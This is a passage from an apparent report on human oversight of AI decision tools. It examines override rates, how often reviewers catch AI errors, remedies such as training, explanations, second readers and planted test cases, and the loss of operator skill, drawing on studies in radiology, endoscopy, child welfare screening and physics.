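Social workers' later visits supported these choices. In the 11 to 15 range, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and for 15 percent of the others. They also opened cases for 21 percent of all screened-in families after the tool's introduction, up from 18 percent before.

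The workers did better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they screened in reports with inflated scores about as often as reports with correct scores of the same size. This reverses the pattern in the mammogram experiments, where experienced readers coped better with false alarms than with missed cancers.

The difference is probably that the Allegheny County workers had evidence the tool lacked. They heard the call, and they could open the county's records directly, where a family's history appeared correctly even when a broken data feed had caused the tool to count it as zero. A mammogram reader has little evidence beyond the image that the software has already analysed.

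De-Arteaga and colleagues give other likely reasons. The workers had time to look at the records. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw data. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well, which is Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of monitors. The tool also showed only a score, without the inputs behind it. If it had listed the inputs, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and never opened the records.

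Workers also had real authority to disagree. They screened out a third of the reports labelled mandatory, even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time, so supervisors must have granted it routinely. A Polish adviser whose manager banned overrides could have had the same information without changing any decisions.

An "error" in this study is a gap between the displayed score and the recalculated one, but the recalculated score can also be wrong about a child. Part of the gap exists because some records changed after the call, for instance when the county identified a different person as the perpetrator. The workers also did not discover the malfunction. They may have simply responded to what they heard and read, without ever thinking that the score was wrong. This makes no difference to the child, but a county that relied on its call workers to report a malfunction might not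 have learned of it for a long time.

The corrections were also incomplete. Workers still screened in 57 percent of the reports that carried the mandatory label by mistake, though some of the families in those reports may have needed a visit for reasons the score didn't cover.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

Allegheny's workers rejected a third of the mandatory labels, and Polish advisers rejected fewer than one in 100 categories. These rates do not establish that the Allegheny workers were careful and the Polish advisers careless, or that the Polish tool was better.

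The override rate is the share of all outputs that the operator changes. With the letters used earlier for the tool's error rate (*e*), the catch rate (*c*) and the wrongful-override rate (*w*):

**override rate = ec + (1 − e)w**

The override rate in a log depends on three numbers that are unknown. Three hypothetical offices each handle 1,000 outputs and override 20, a rate of 2 percent.

| Office | Tool's errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs changed | Errors left |
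|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, perfect operator | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor tool, inattentive operator | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Very good tool, operator who changes the wrong cases | 10 | 1 | 19 | 28 |

The second row would look the same if the operator noticed all 100 errors but her manager tolerated only 20 overrides. The deployer can't tell from the log whether an operator is in that position and needs a different manager, or is inattentive and needs more time or better training.

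High rates are just as ambiguous. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Across 960 notes, the median edit changed 9 percent of the words, and 14.9 percent of the notes were not edited. Individual physicians changed between 1.9 and 69.3 percent of the words on average, and ear, nose and throat specialists changed far more than family doctors did. Some of this variation may reflect how well the software handles each specialty, and some must reflect taste. A physician could rewrite two thirds of every note and still leave in a wrong drug dose, or change a single word and fix the only important error.

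It is also unclear why the NYU clinicians ignored four in five drafts. They may have spotted errors, disliked the style or found typing quicker.

To tell these cases apart, a deployer needs to keep the tool's original output and version, the operator's final decision, and the information that the tool and the operator each had. Allegheny County could analyse the fault in its tool only because it could compare displayed scores with recalculated ones. The operator should also record whether each change corrected an error or made the output suit her preferences. One click is enough for this, since a long form would discourage overrides.

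Time is also worth recording because a very short average, such as 1.2 seconds, shows that nobody read the file. A longer average, such as 331 seconds, does not show whether the clinician spent the time reading the patient's chart or greeting the patient.

None of these records shows which errors the operator accepted. To find those errors, a qualified person has to re-examine a random sample of accepted outputs, working from the source material without seeing what the tool or the first operator decided. Deployers are more likely to lack a record of this review than any of the others, because the review costs money and the cases look settled.

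Suppose a hospital's AI tool produced 10,000 outputs and operators changed 200 of them. A second reviewer examines all 200 changes and finds that 150 corrected an error and 50 made a correct output wrong. She also examines 500 of the 9,800 accepted outputs and finds 10 wrong, which implies about 196 errors among all the accepted outputs. The tool therefore made about 346 errors, an error rate of 3.5 percent. The operators caught 150 of them, or 43 percent, and wrongly overrode about 0.5 percent of the correct outputs. Review reduced the number of errors from about 346 to about 246.

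The estimate is rough, because 10 errors in a sample of 500 could easily have been 5 or 18. The true catch rate might be anywhere from about 30 to 60 percent. That range still rules out both an operator who catches every error and one who approves everything. Smaller samples can mislead badly, because if 1 percent of accepted outputs are wrong, a sample of 100 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no errors.

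Waiting for outcomes takes less work than a second review, but outcomes are often missing for the cases that matter. Allegheny County sends nobody to the families it screens out, so it can learn of a mistake only if someone reports the child again or the child comes to harm. When an insurer refuses a claim, it has an outcome to check only if the patient appeals.

An override log also contains only the overrides that operators made. To learn about the ones they didn't make, a deployer would have to ask them, preferably anonymously, which outputs they wanted to change and what stopped them. If a Polish ministry had asked its advisers this, it could have found out that some managers forbade overrides, which data on the algorithm would not have revealed.

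## Training, explanations and review procedures meant to raise the catch rate

If a hospital samples its accepted outputs and finds that its radiologists catch 43 percent of the tool's errors, it can try to raise that figure by training them, asking the vendor for explanations, changing the order in which they see the image and the suggestion, or paying a second reader. To test a remedy, researchers have to plant errors, give the remedy to only some operators, and count the correct outputs that operators wrongly override as well as the errors they catch. Few studies do all of this, so most of the effects below are less certain than their percentages make them seem.

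### Courses in AI

Training courses are the easiest remedy to document, and the AI Act's AI literacy requirement encouraged companies to offer them. The courses are meant to make people read language models' answers more sceptically by teaching them how the models go wrong.

The trial by Qazi and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether training helps people catch AI errors. Wrong ChatGPT advice lowered the scores of 44 physicians in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six cases and were free to use other sources and to ignore ChatGPT. About 70 percent of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

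Physicians who received error-free advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for physicians who received wrong advice in three of the six cases. If the whole difference comes from those three cases, the second group was right in about 62 percent of them, and some of those correct diagnoses probably came from physicians who never opened the advice.

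Physicians are quite easy to mislead even after 20 hours of training. Whether the training helped is unknown, because every participant had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same problem. In that trial, trained physicians scored 71.4 percent with a language model and 42.6 percent without one. Both groups had received AI education and differed only in their access to the model, so the results don't test the paper's conclusion that such education is critically needed.

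### Practice on the tool's own mistakes

Practice on known wrong outputs might teach a radiologist that her software does badly on women with breast implants, which a general course can't do. A small experiment from 2008 suggests that such practice works, though narrowly.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half of them also experienced failures during training, when the aid did not respond to two of ten faults.

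In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures. When the aid later missed another fault, the two groups failed at similar rates (22 and 18 percent), presumably because the others had learned from the first miss, though in a hospital such a miss could harm a patient.

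When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. The analysis included only 23 students, so the percentages are rough. Practice with missed alarms had made students watch only for missed alarms. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch for missed alarms any more closely. This pattern matters for course design, because radiologists who practise on false alarms may get no better at finding the tumours that the software misses.

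A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. Training people to open the right screens won't help if they don't take in what the screens show.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of older research, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Bahner's results are consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", but the fall from 80 to 18 percent is still a large improvement for a few hours' work.

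Training can also teach users where a tool fails. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes a method that looks for the kinds of cases in which people rely on an AI wrongly, describes each kind in plain words and teaches it to users. On a task with road images, people alone and the AI alone were each right about 79 percent of the time, while people using the AI without this training were right 77.2 percent of the time. The training raised their accuracy, but a simpler version without those specific lessons did not raise it significantly. On general-knowledge questions, where the AI was 20 percentage points more accurate than people, the training made no difference. The AI's written answers often included words of doubt, which may already have given users the warning they needed.

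Radiology departments could get similar lessons from their own records. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* recommends that residents review cases in which the AI and expert readers disagreed, and write down why they would accept or override the AI, but it doesn't test the idea. Any such lesson goes out of date when the vendor changes the model.

### Warnings about errors

The shortest form of training is a single sentence about the AI's accuracy. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to classify tissue samples for a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells predominated. A supposed AI labelled each of 60 samples and was always wrong about one particular mixture, which appeared 10 times. Students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29 percent of those 10 samples, compared with 20 percent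 for students who had read that 80 percent of its recommendations were correct and 13 percent for those who had read that 20 percent were wrong.

The warning didn't make students reject correct labels more often. Its benefit, compared with uninformed students, was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. In a later experiment, people who were warned and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

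A one-sentence reminder worked here, although Skitka's cockpit students ignored the word "Verify" beside each instruction. The evidence here was beside the label and took a second or two to check, whereas Skitka's students were also steering with a joystick and watching for other events. A reminder to check probably works best when checking is easy, so it may help less with a 200-page patient record.

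### Explanations that people can check

The FDA's fourth criterion is based on the assumption that a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it. This is true of some explanations. For example, if software highlights its route through a maze, anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested explanations in two tasks. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People relied on wrong suggestions least when they got full explanations, more with partial explanations, and most with none. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research for the general rule that explanations stop people from accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking a suggestion easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

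Explanations of medical recommendations often don't help clinicians check whether the recommendation is right. In 2021 Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short texts, and scored the choices against those of expert psychopharmacologists. Clinicians were less accurate when given wrong recommendations with brief, easily understood explanations than when given no recommendation. If the software recommends a drug and gives the patient's poor sleep as the reason, the clinician can confirm that the patient sleeps badly. This doesn't tell her whether the drug is the right one, but it may make her more confident in the recommendation.

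The largest test of image explanations gave a similar result. In a 2023 JAMA study, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some saw only the AI's predictions, while others also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the AI. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over (Medical Xpress, 2023).

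| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary AI with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, a difference that could be chance. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, describes the hope that such explanations could reduce the harm from biased models by helping clinicians identify incorrect reasoning. A heatmap over the bones instead of the lungs is a clue that something is wrong, but a clinician must know what a sound heatmap looks like to notice it. She must also still work out for herself whether the patient has pneumonia.

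Two studies of skin images look more favourable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with the AI's predictions and 82.7 percent when they also saw explanations. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. These averages include both correct and incorrect predictions, so explanations could have raised accuracy just by persuading hesitant dermatologists to accept correct predictions, without helping anyone catch an error.

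Orson Xu and colleagues (2026) had nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnose skin conditions with an AI that gave explanations in fluent prose. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that these explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. Xu interprets this to mean that experts can compare the explanation with what they already know, while laypeople treat it as part of the evidence.

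Explanations may help qualified operators, but written reasoning may also weaken the advantage of expertise. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on tutoring decisions. When the AI showed a wrong label with no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66.0 percent of the time and the public 75.5 percent. When it showed written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

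The difference may come from what each expert could check the reasoning against. Xu's physicians could use a photograph and their years of experience examining skin. Deciding whether a tutor should praise or correct a pupil is more a matter of judgement, so a plausible argument for the wrong answer is harder to refute. A deployer deciding whether to buy explanations could ask what an operator would check to prove one false. Explanations are probably worth having if the operator can check them against a marked spot on an image or a line in the patient's record.

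### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

An operator who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. When reading a scan, she can also record a tumour before the software shows her an image with nothing marked. In Xu's experiment, both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first, and fluent explanations made this worse.

Other studies found little benefit from having people judge a case before seeing the AI's output. Reading the image first barely protected Pesapane's radiologists from altered recommendations. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases. Those who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85 percent, and those who answered first and then revised averaged 82 percent, a difference that was not significant. The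 group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

Differences between the studies can explain these seemingly conflicting results. Everett's team planted no errors, and the AI was usually right, so physicians who deferred to it mostly benefited. In Pesapane's experiment, the wrong recommendations were only one category away from the AI's original ones, and a radiologist who hesitates between two neighbouring categories can switch without feeling that she has abandoned her own judgment. Answering first probably protects people best against errors that clearly contradict their first answer.

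Everett's procedure also had a flaw that deployers could easily copy. Physicians in the group that answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis 48 percent of the time, against 3 percent when the AI had gone first. The AI had been told to disregard the physician's answer but apparently didn't always do so. A physician with a wrong diagnosis could get her own mistake back as a second opinion. The remedy is to run the AI on the case alone, store its answer, and show it only after the physician has committed to hers.

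Answering before seeing the AI's output took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds once Everett's team excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions. For a physician who sees 25 patients a day, that adds 24 to 38 minutes. It also gives the hospital a record, which few hospitals have, of how often the AI led physicians to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Agreement from the AI can also be a risk, because a radiology resident who has missed a tumour may become more confident after seeing that the software missed it too. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

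### Forced pauses

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think, known as cognitive forcing functions. Online participants chose healthier substitutes for meal ingredients, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to click to see it, and others had to wait for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply saw the suggestion and an explanation.

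Participants disliked the versions that helped them most. Those versions also mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, and a hospital can't assume that all of its staff do. Communications of the ACM quotes a researcher who expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate the extra effort, but warns that people usually abandon systems that demand more thought in routine work. An operator can't always abandon a tool that her employer requires, but she can learn to click through a pause without stopping to think.

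The wording of the prompts given to reviewers also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, with errors planted in three of five projects. Reviews were most accurate when people were asked about the plan's assumptions. "What if" questions led to less accurate reviews than no questions, although few of the differences in over-reliance were statistically significant.

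Pausing on every case also leaves reviewers with little attention for each one. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and focus on borderline cases. This saves time, but reviewers then miss errors the AI makes with high confidence on cases that look easy.

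### Signals of doubt and links to the source

Software that shows which outputs are doubtful could help operators decide where to spend their time. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Each physician worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families rated the advice, and the physicians saw the average.

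Physicians with the signal scored 7.6 points higher overall. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, they scored about 15 points higher on each of those, which would be one of the larger effects among the remedies in this section. The plausible range for the overall gain is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

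The light works only if the other models detect the error. They may easily detect an error deliberately inserted into otherwise good advice. But when ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake and show a green light. A physician who has learned to rely on the light would then have less reason to check. A hospital should therefore test such a signal on errors the tool makes on its own before buying one.

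Showing the AI's confidence can also help. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several interface features, reports that showing confidence led people to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Showing the AI's past performance seemed to make people follow it more even when it was wrong.

Links from an AI tool's output to its source make the output easier to check. Some medical note-writing software lets a doctor select a sentence in the note and see the part of the conversation it came from. An invented sentence would have no matching passage, so the doctor could catch it with one click. Links can't reveal omissions, such as an allergy missing from the note, because there is no sentence to select.

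A link can also make a claim seem credible when the source doesn't support it. Liu and colleagues audited four AI search engines in 2023 and found that the citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences. Today's systems are probably much better, but a reader who doesn't open the link hasn't checked the claim.

### A second reviewer

Two people should catch more errors than one, but the result depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and two operators each catch 60 percent of the wrong outputs and wrongly override 2 percent of the correct ones. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated.

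| Rule | Tool's errors corrected | Correct outputs changed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| Two operators, and either can change the output | 42 | 38 | 46 |
| Two operators, who must agree on a change | 18 | Fewer than 1 | 32 |
| Two operators, and a third like them settles disagreements | 32 | 1 | 19 |

If two people review each case and either can overrule the tool, the catch rate rises from 60 to 84 percent, but the decisions get worse because wrongful overrides double. Sending disagreements to a third person, who would see only about 61 of the 1,000 cases, halves the errors. Many European breast-screening programmes already use two readers and an arbitrator.

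The real gain will be smaller, since two readers' mistakes are usually related, especially if both see the software's suggestion. People may also work less hard when they know someone else is checking. In a 2018 laboratory study by Cymek, participants who monitored an automated system with a partner checked it less than those who monitored it alone. This may partly explain why Skitka's co-pilots made no difference. A hospital can reduce the problem by hiding each reader's answer from the other and recording both, so that neither can rely on the other unnoticed.

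The main cost of adding a second reader is their salary. In a cheaper arrangement, the second person reads only the cases where a missed error would do serious harm, and reads them without the AI.

### Planting errors in live work

For decades, airports have tested baggage screeners during ordinary shifts. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the image learns immediately that it was a test, and one who lets the bag through learns that she missed it.

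A hospital could test whether radiologists catch AI errors by using old mammograms from women whose cancer a biopsy later confirmed. The software would add one to the day's list with a suggested rating of BI-RADS 2 (benign), wait for the radiologist to sign, then tell the radiologist it was a test and delete the entry. An insurer could test its claim reviewers the same way, using closed claims in which an outside doctor had overturned the refusal.

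Planting cases with known AI errors in a radiologist's normal workload would measure how often she catches that tool's errors at her usual speed and late in a shift, which a licence does not measure. British breast-screening radiologists already read sets of test mammograms, which measure their skill well, but they know they are being tested. Comparing their scores on those sets with their scores on planted cases would show how much worse they perform in routine work.

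The tests might also raise the catch rate directly, by countering a loss of vigilance. AHRQ, the US agency for health-care research, warns that people can become less vigilant when an AI rarely errs. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback made people miss fewer rare targets later. But the practice seems to have worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target, so false alarms are likely to rise as well.

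For that reason a deployer should also plant outputs that look odd and are correct, and count how many the operator changes.

Measuring one radiologist's catch rate takes time. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see 50 planted errors if the hospital planted one in every hundred. If she caught 30, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent. That estimate is good enough to identify someone who has stopped looking, but too imprecise to rank colleagues or set their pay. Pooling results across a department would produce useful numbers sooner, and the hospital could use them to compare two versions of the software or two shift lengths.

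A planted test case could do serious harm if it entered a real patient's record, so the software must hold it back until the test is over. Operators should know that tests take place, but not when. A low score can mean either that an operator missed the errors or that they weren't allowed to correct them.

### Keeping the skill to catch errors

All these remedies assume that the operator could do the job without the tool. A 2025 study of endoscopists raised the possibility that even experienced specialists can lose some of that ability within months.

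Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. After its introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of about a fifth. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

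Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, calls this the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can weaken unaided performance, and suggests that doctors lose diagnostic skill because they practise less. Detection fell, but the study can't establish why, because it had no comparison centres without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The doctors were also busier, performing 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, and hurried doctors find fewer adenomas.

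The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3 percent, also lower than the rate before the software arrived, which is a further reason for caution. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as many trials have reported, something else may have been lowering detection in all the later examinations. Or the doctors may have lost so much skill that the software only partly made up for it, though three months seems a short time for that to happen to people who had done thousands of examinations. They may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, a habit of attention that would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

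To test whether endoscopists lose skill after they start using AI software, a hospital could show them the same recorded examinations before the software arrives and every few months afterwards, which would keep patients and workload constant. A fall in scores would suggest lost skill, while steady scores alongside falling detection at work would suggest haste or inattention.

Aviation research offers some evidence about which skills fade. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised these skills. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation usually did for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Recognising failures is also the main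 task of an operator who reviews AI outputs.

Regular work without the tool should help operators preserve these skills, but if the tool is good, some patients will miss its benefit. Practicing on recorded cases avoids this problem. Operators can also answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, which gives them practice on every patient while keeping the AI's help.

Trainees need more protection than specialists because they may never develop diagnostic skill, a problem *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* calls "never-skilling". The review describes a supervision method in which trainees must state their own diagnostic reasoning before they look at the AI's. A resident who has always had an AI-suggested category on the screen could meet every licensing rule and still have little experience reading mammograms without one.

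## When the tool is more accurate than the person checking it

A specialist who keeps all her skill can still become less accurate than a tool that keeps improving. Suppose software decides correctly 95 percent of the time whether to recall a woman for more tests, and a radiologist working alone is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 140 of 1,000 mammograms. The software will be right in about 95 of those cases and the radiologist in about 45. If her answer always prevails, the hospital gets her error rate of 10 percent instead of the software's 5 percent.

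She could still correct up to 45 of the software's 50 errors if she could tell when she was right to disagree. Disagreeing isn't enough reason to overrule the software, because it is right in about two out of three disagreements. She needs further evidence, such as an earlier scan that the software didn't have.

A reviewer is usually considered qualified if she could have made the decision well herself. When the tool decides better than she does, this ability no longer shows that she can improve its decisions, but other things might. She may have information the tool lacks, as Allegheny County's call workers did. She may be able to check an answer she couldn't have produced, just as a paralegal can look up a citation without being able to write the brief. Knowing where the tool does badly would also help her, since a tool that is better on average can be much worse for some groups, such as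 women with breast implants.

### Endoscopists who rejected correct advice

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. Doctors use a camera on a flexible tube to look for early abnormal growth, which is easy to miss. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment in which 22 endoscopists judged 96 videos with and without an AI system that coloured suspicious areas. Just over half the videos showed abnormal growth or early cancer.

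Across 1,034 decisions, the AI was right in 880 (85 percent). The endoscopists were right in 710 (69 percent) without the AI and 770 (74 percent) with it. The AI helped, but they would have been right more often if they had accepted all its suggestions.

The endoscopists caught 55 of the AI's 154 errors. But they ended with a wrong diagnosis in 165 cases where the AI was right, which is 16 percent of all decisions and 19 percent of the AI's correct outputs. In terms of the residual-error formula, their review turned 154 errors into 264. In all but 11 of the 165 cases, the endoscopist had been wrong before seeing the AI's output and didn't change her mind. In those 11 she dropped a correct diagnosis that the AI supported. (The study's abstract describes these 11 as 9 percent of initially correct diagnoses, but they are 9 percent of the decisions that the endoscopists changed.)

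| | Non-experts (18) | Experts (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 68% | 71% |
| Right with AI | 75% | 74% |
| Corrected their own error when the AI was right | 38% | 28% |
| Ended wrong although the AI was right | 19% | 19% |
| Ended right although the AI was wrong | 37% | 33% |

The experts started slightly ahead and lost that lead because they learned less from the AI. Roser and colleagues also found that when the AI was right and an endoscopist changed her answer, experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change it in the wrong direction (5 of 21 changes against 6 of 76). They attribute this to algorithm aversion, a preference for one's own judgement over a computer's. This is plausible because the experts were more confident than the non-experts whether or not the AI was right. But there were only four experts, so one who resisted the AI's advice could account for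 much of the difference.

Endoscopists often couldn't explain afterwards why they had disregarded the AI, beyond saying that its suggestion "did not feel right". Flickering on the display may have contributed by making a mark look like a mistake. In 82 percent of the cases where endoscopists corrected an error, the coloured area had stayed on the screen continuously for more than three seconds.

Roser and colleagues estimate that blind trust in the AI would have made about 16 percent more decisions correct. That estimate leaves out the 55 AI errors that the endoscopists caught. With those included, the net gain would have been about 11 percentage points. The videos also came from a single German hospital, and the AI might be less accurate elsewhere.

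Emergency physicians resisted correct advice too. In the Turkish chest X-ray study by Cırıl and colleagues, the AI was always right. When physicians missed a collapsed lung and the software then drew a box around it, they still didn't order a CT scan 38 percent of the time. The figure is rough, because the two answers in about 30 percent of the physicians' pairs contradicted each other.

### People with AI against AI alone

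*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make results worse than the AI's alone.

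In two experiments, people worked with AIs that were each right 73 percent of the time. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. A likely explanation for the difference is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

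The AI systems in those experiments are now several generations old, but later research in health care doesn't clearly contradict the result. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025. Of these, 121 reported benefits from combining people with AI, but the usual comparison was with clinicians working alone. Only 36 of the 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison also reported how the AI did by itself. Without that figure, a study can show that AI helps doctors but not that doctors improve on the AI. Strong and colleagues also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams seldom outperform both the clinician and the AI.

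As the tools improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the AI was more accurate than the person. A person checking the AI still won't necessarily make the results worse. Vaccaro's result is an average over experiments in which most participants had the same information as the AI and no training in when to overrule it.

### Physics problems where the experts were wrong

A test of current models shows how hard it can be to tell whether the tool or the person checking it is mistaken. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in different areas of theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

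Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, the model's answer was right in every case. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations in leading physics benchmarks.

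If these experts had been operators with the final say, each of those corrections would have wrongly overridden the model, even though the expert knew the subject as well as almost anyone and had worked through the problem. The model's answers were kept because the graders treated a disagreement as a reason to check both solutions. A hospital could adopt the same rule, but applying it often would be expensive, since rechecking can take an expert hours and the original answer cost less than a cup of coffee. It would also miss any error that the expert and the model share, because nobody has a reason to recheck an answer they agree on. Some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

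Disagreements are also often easier to settle in physics than in medicine, because two people can go through a calculation line by line until one of them finds the mistake. Doctors who disagree about a treatment may never find out who was right.

The models still made errors that a much weaker physicist could have caught. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra rejected two solvable problems as impossible. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the problems, got one wrong because it used starting data from a published paper instead of the data given in the question. A student could have noticed this by comparing the answer with the question. So a reviewer who can't do the calculation may still be qualified to check whether the tool answered the right question.

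Chandra and colleagues think that physics still needs human experts, but mostly to direct the research, for example by choosing worthwhile problems and switching to an easier one when the first proves too hard. These experts may rarely be the best people to check the algebra.

### Why rare errors are harder to find

A more accurate tool's remaining errors are also harder to catch. Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as people did with the targets in Wolfe's 2005 search experiment. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

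In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this at an American breast-screening practice. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload, in which cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a separate session, where half of the women had cancer, they missed 12 percent. Part of the difference may come from the setting, since people who know they are in an experiment may try harder. But laboratory experiments that change only the frequency of the target find the same effect.

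People miss rare errors partly because they stop searching sooner when they rarely find one. They also want more evidence before they report anything, which is partly reasonable. Suppose an output looks odd to a radiologist in 90 percent of the cases where the software is wrong and 5 percent of the cases where it is right. If the software is wrong 50 times in 1,000, about half of the odd-looking outputs are wrong. If it is wrong once in 1,000, fewer than 2 percent are. She would then be right to accept nearly all the odd-looking outputs, but she would probably accept the one real error too.

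A hospital therefore can't assume that the catch rate it measures for its radiologists with this year's software will still apply once the vendor has removed most of the software's errors.

### The case for a person on every decision

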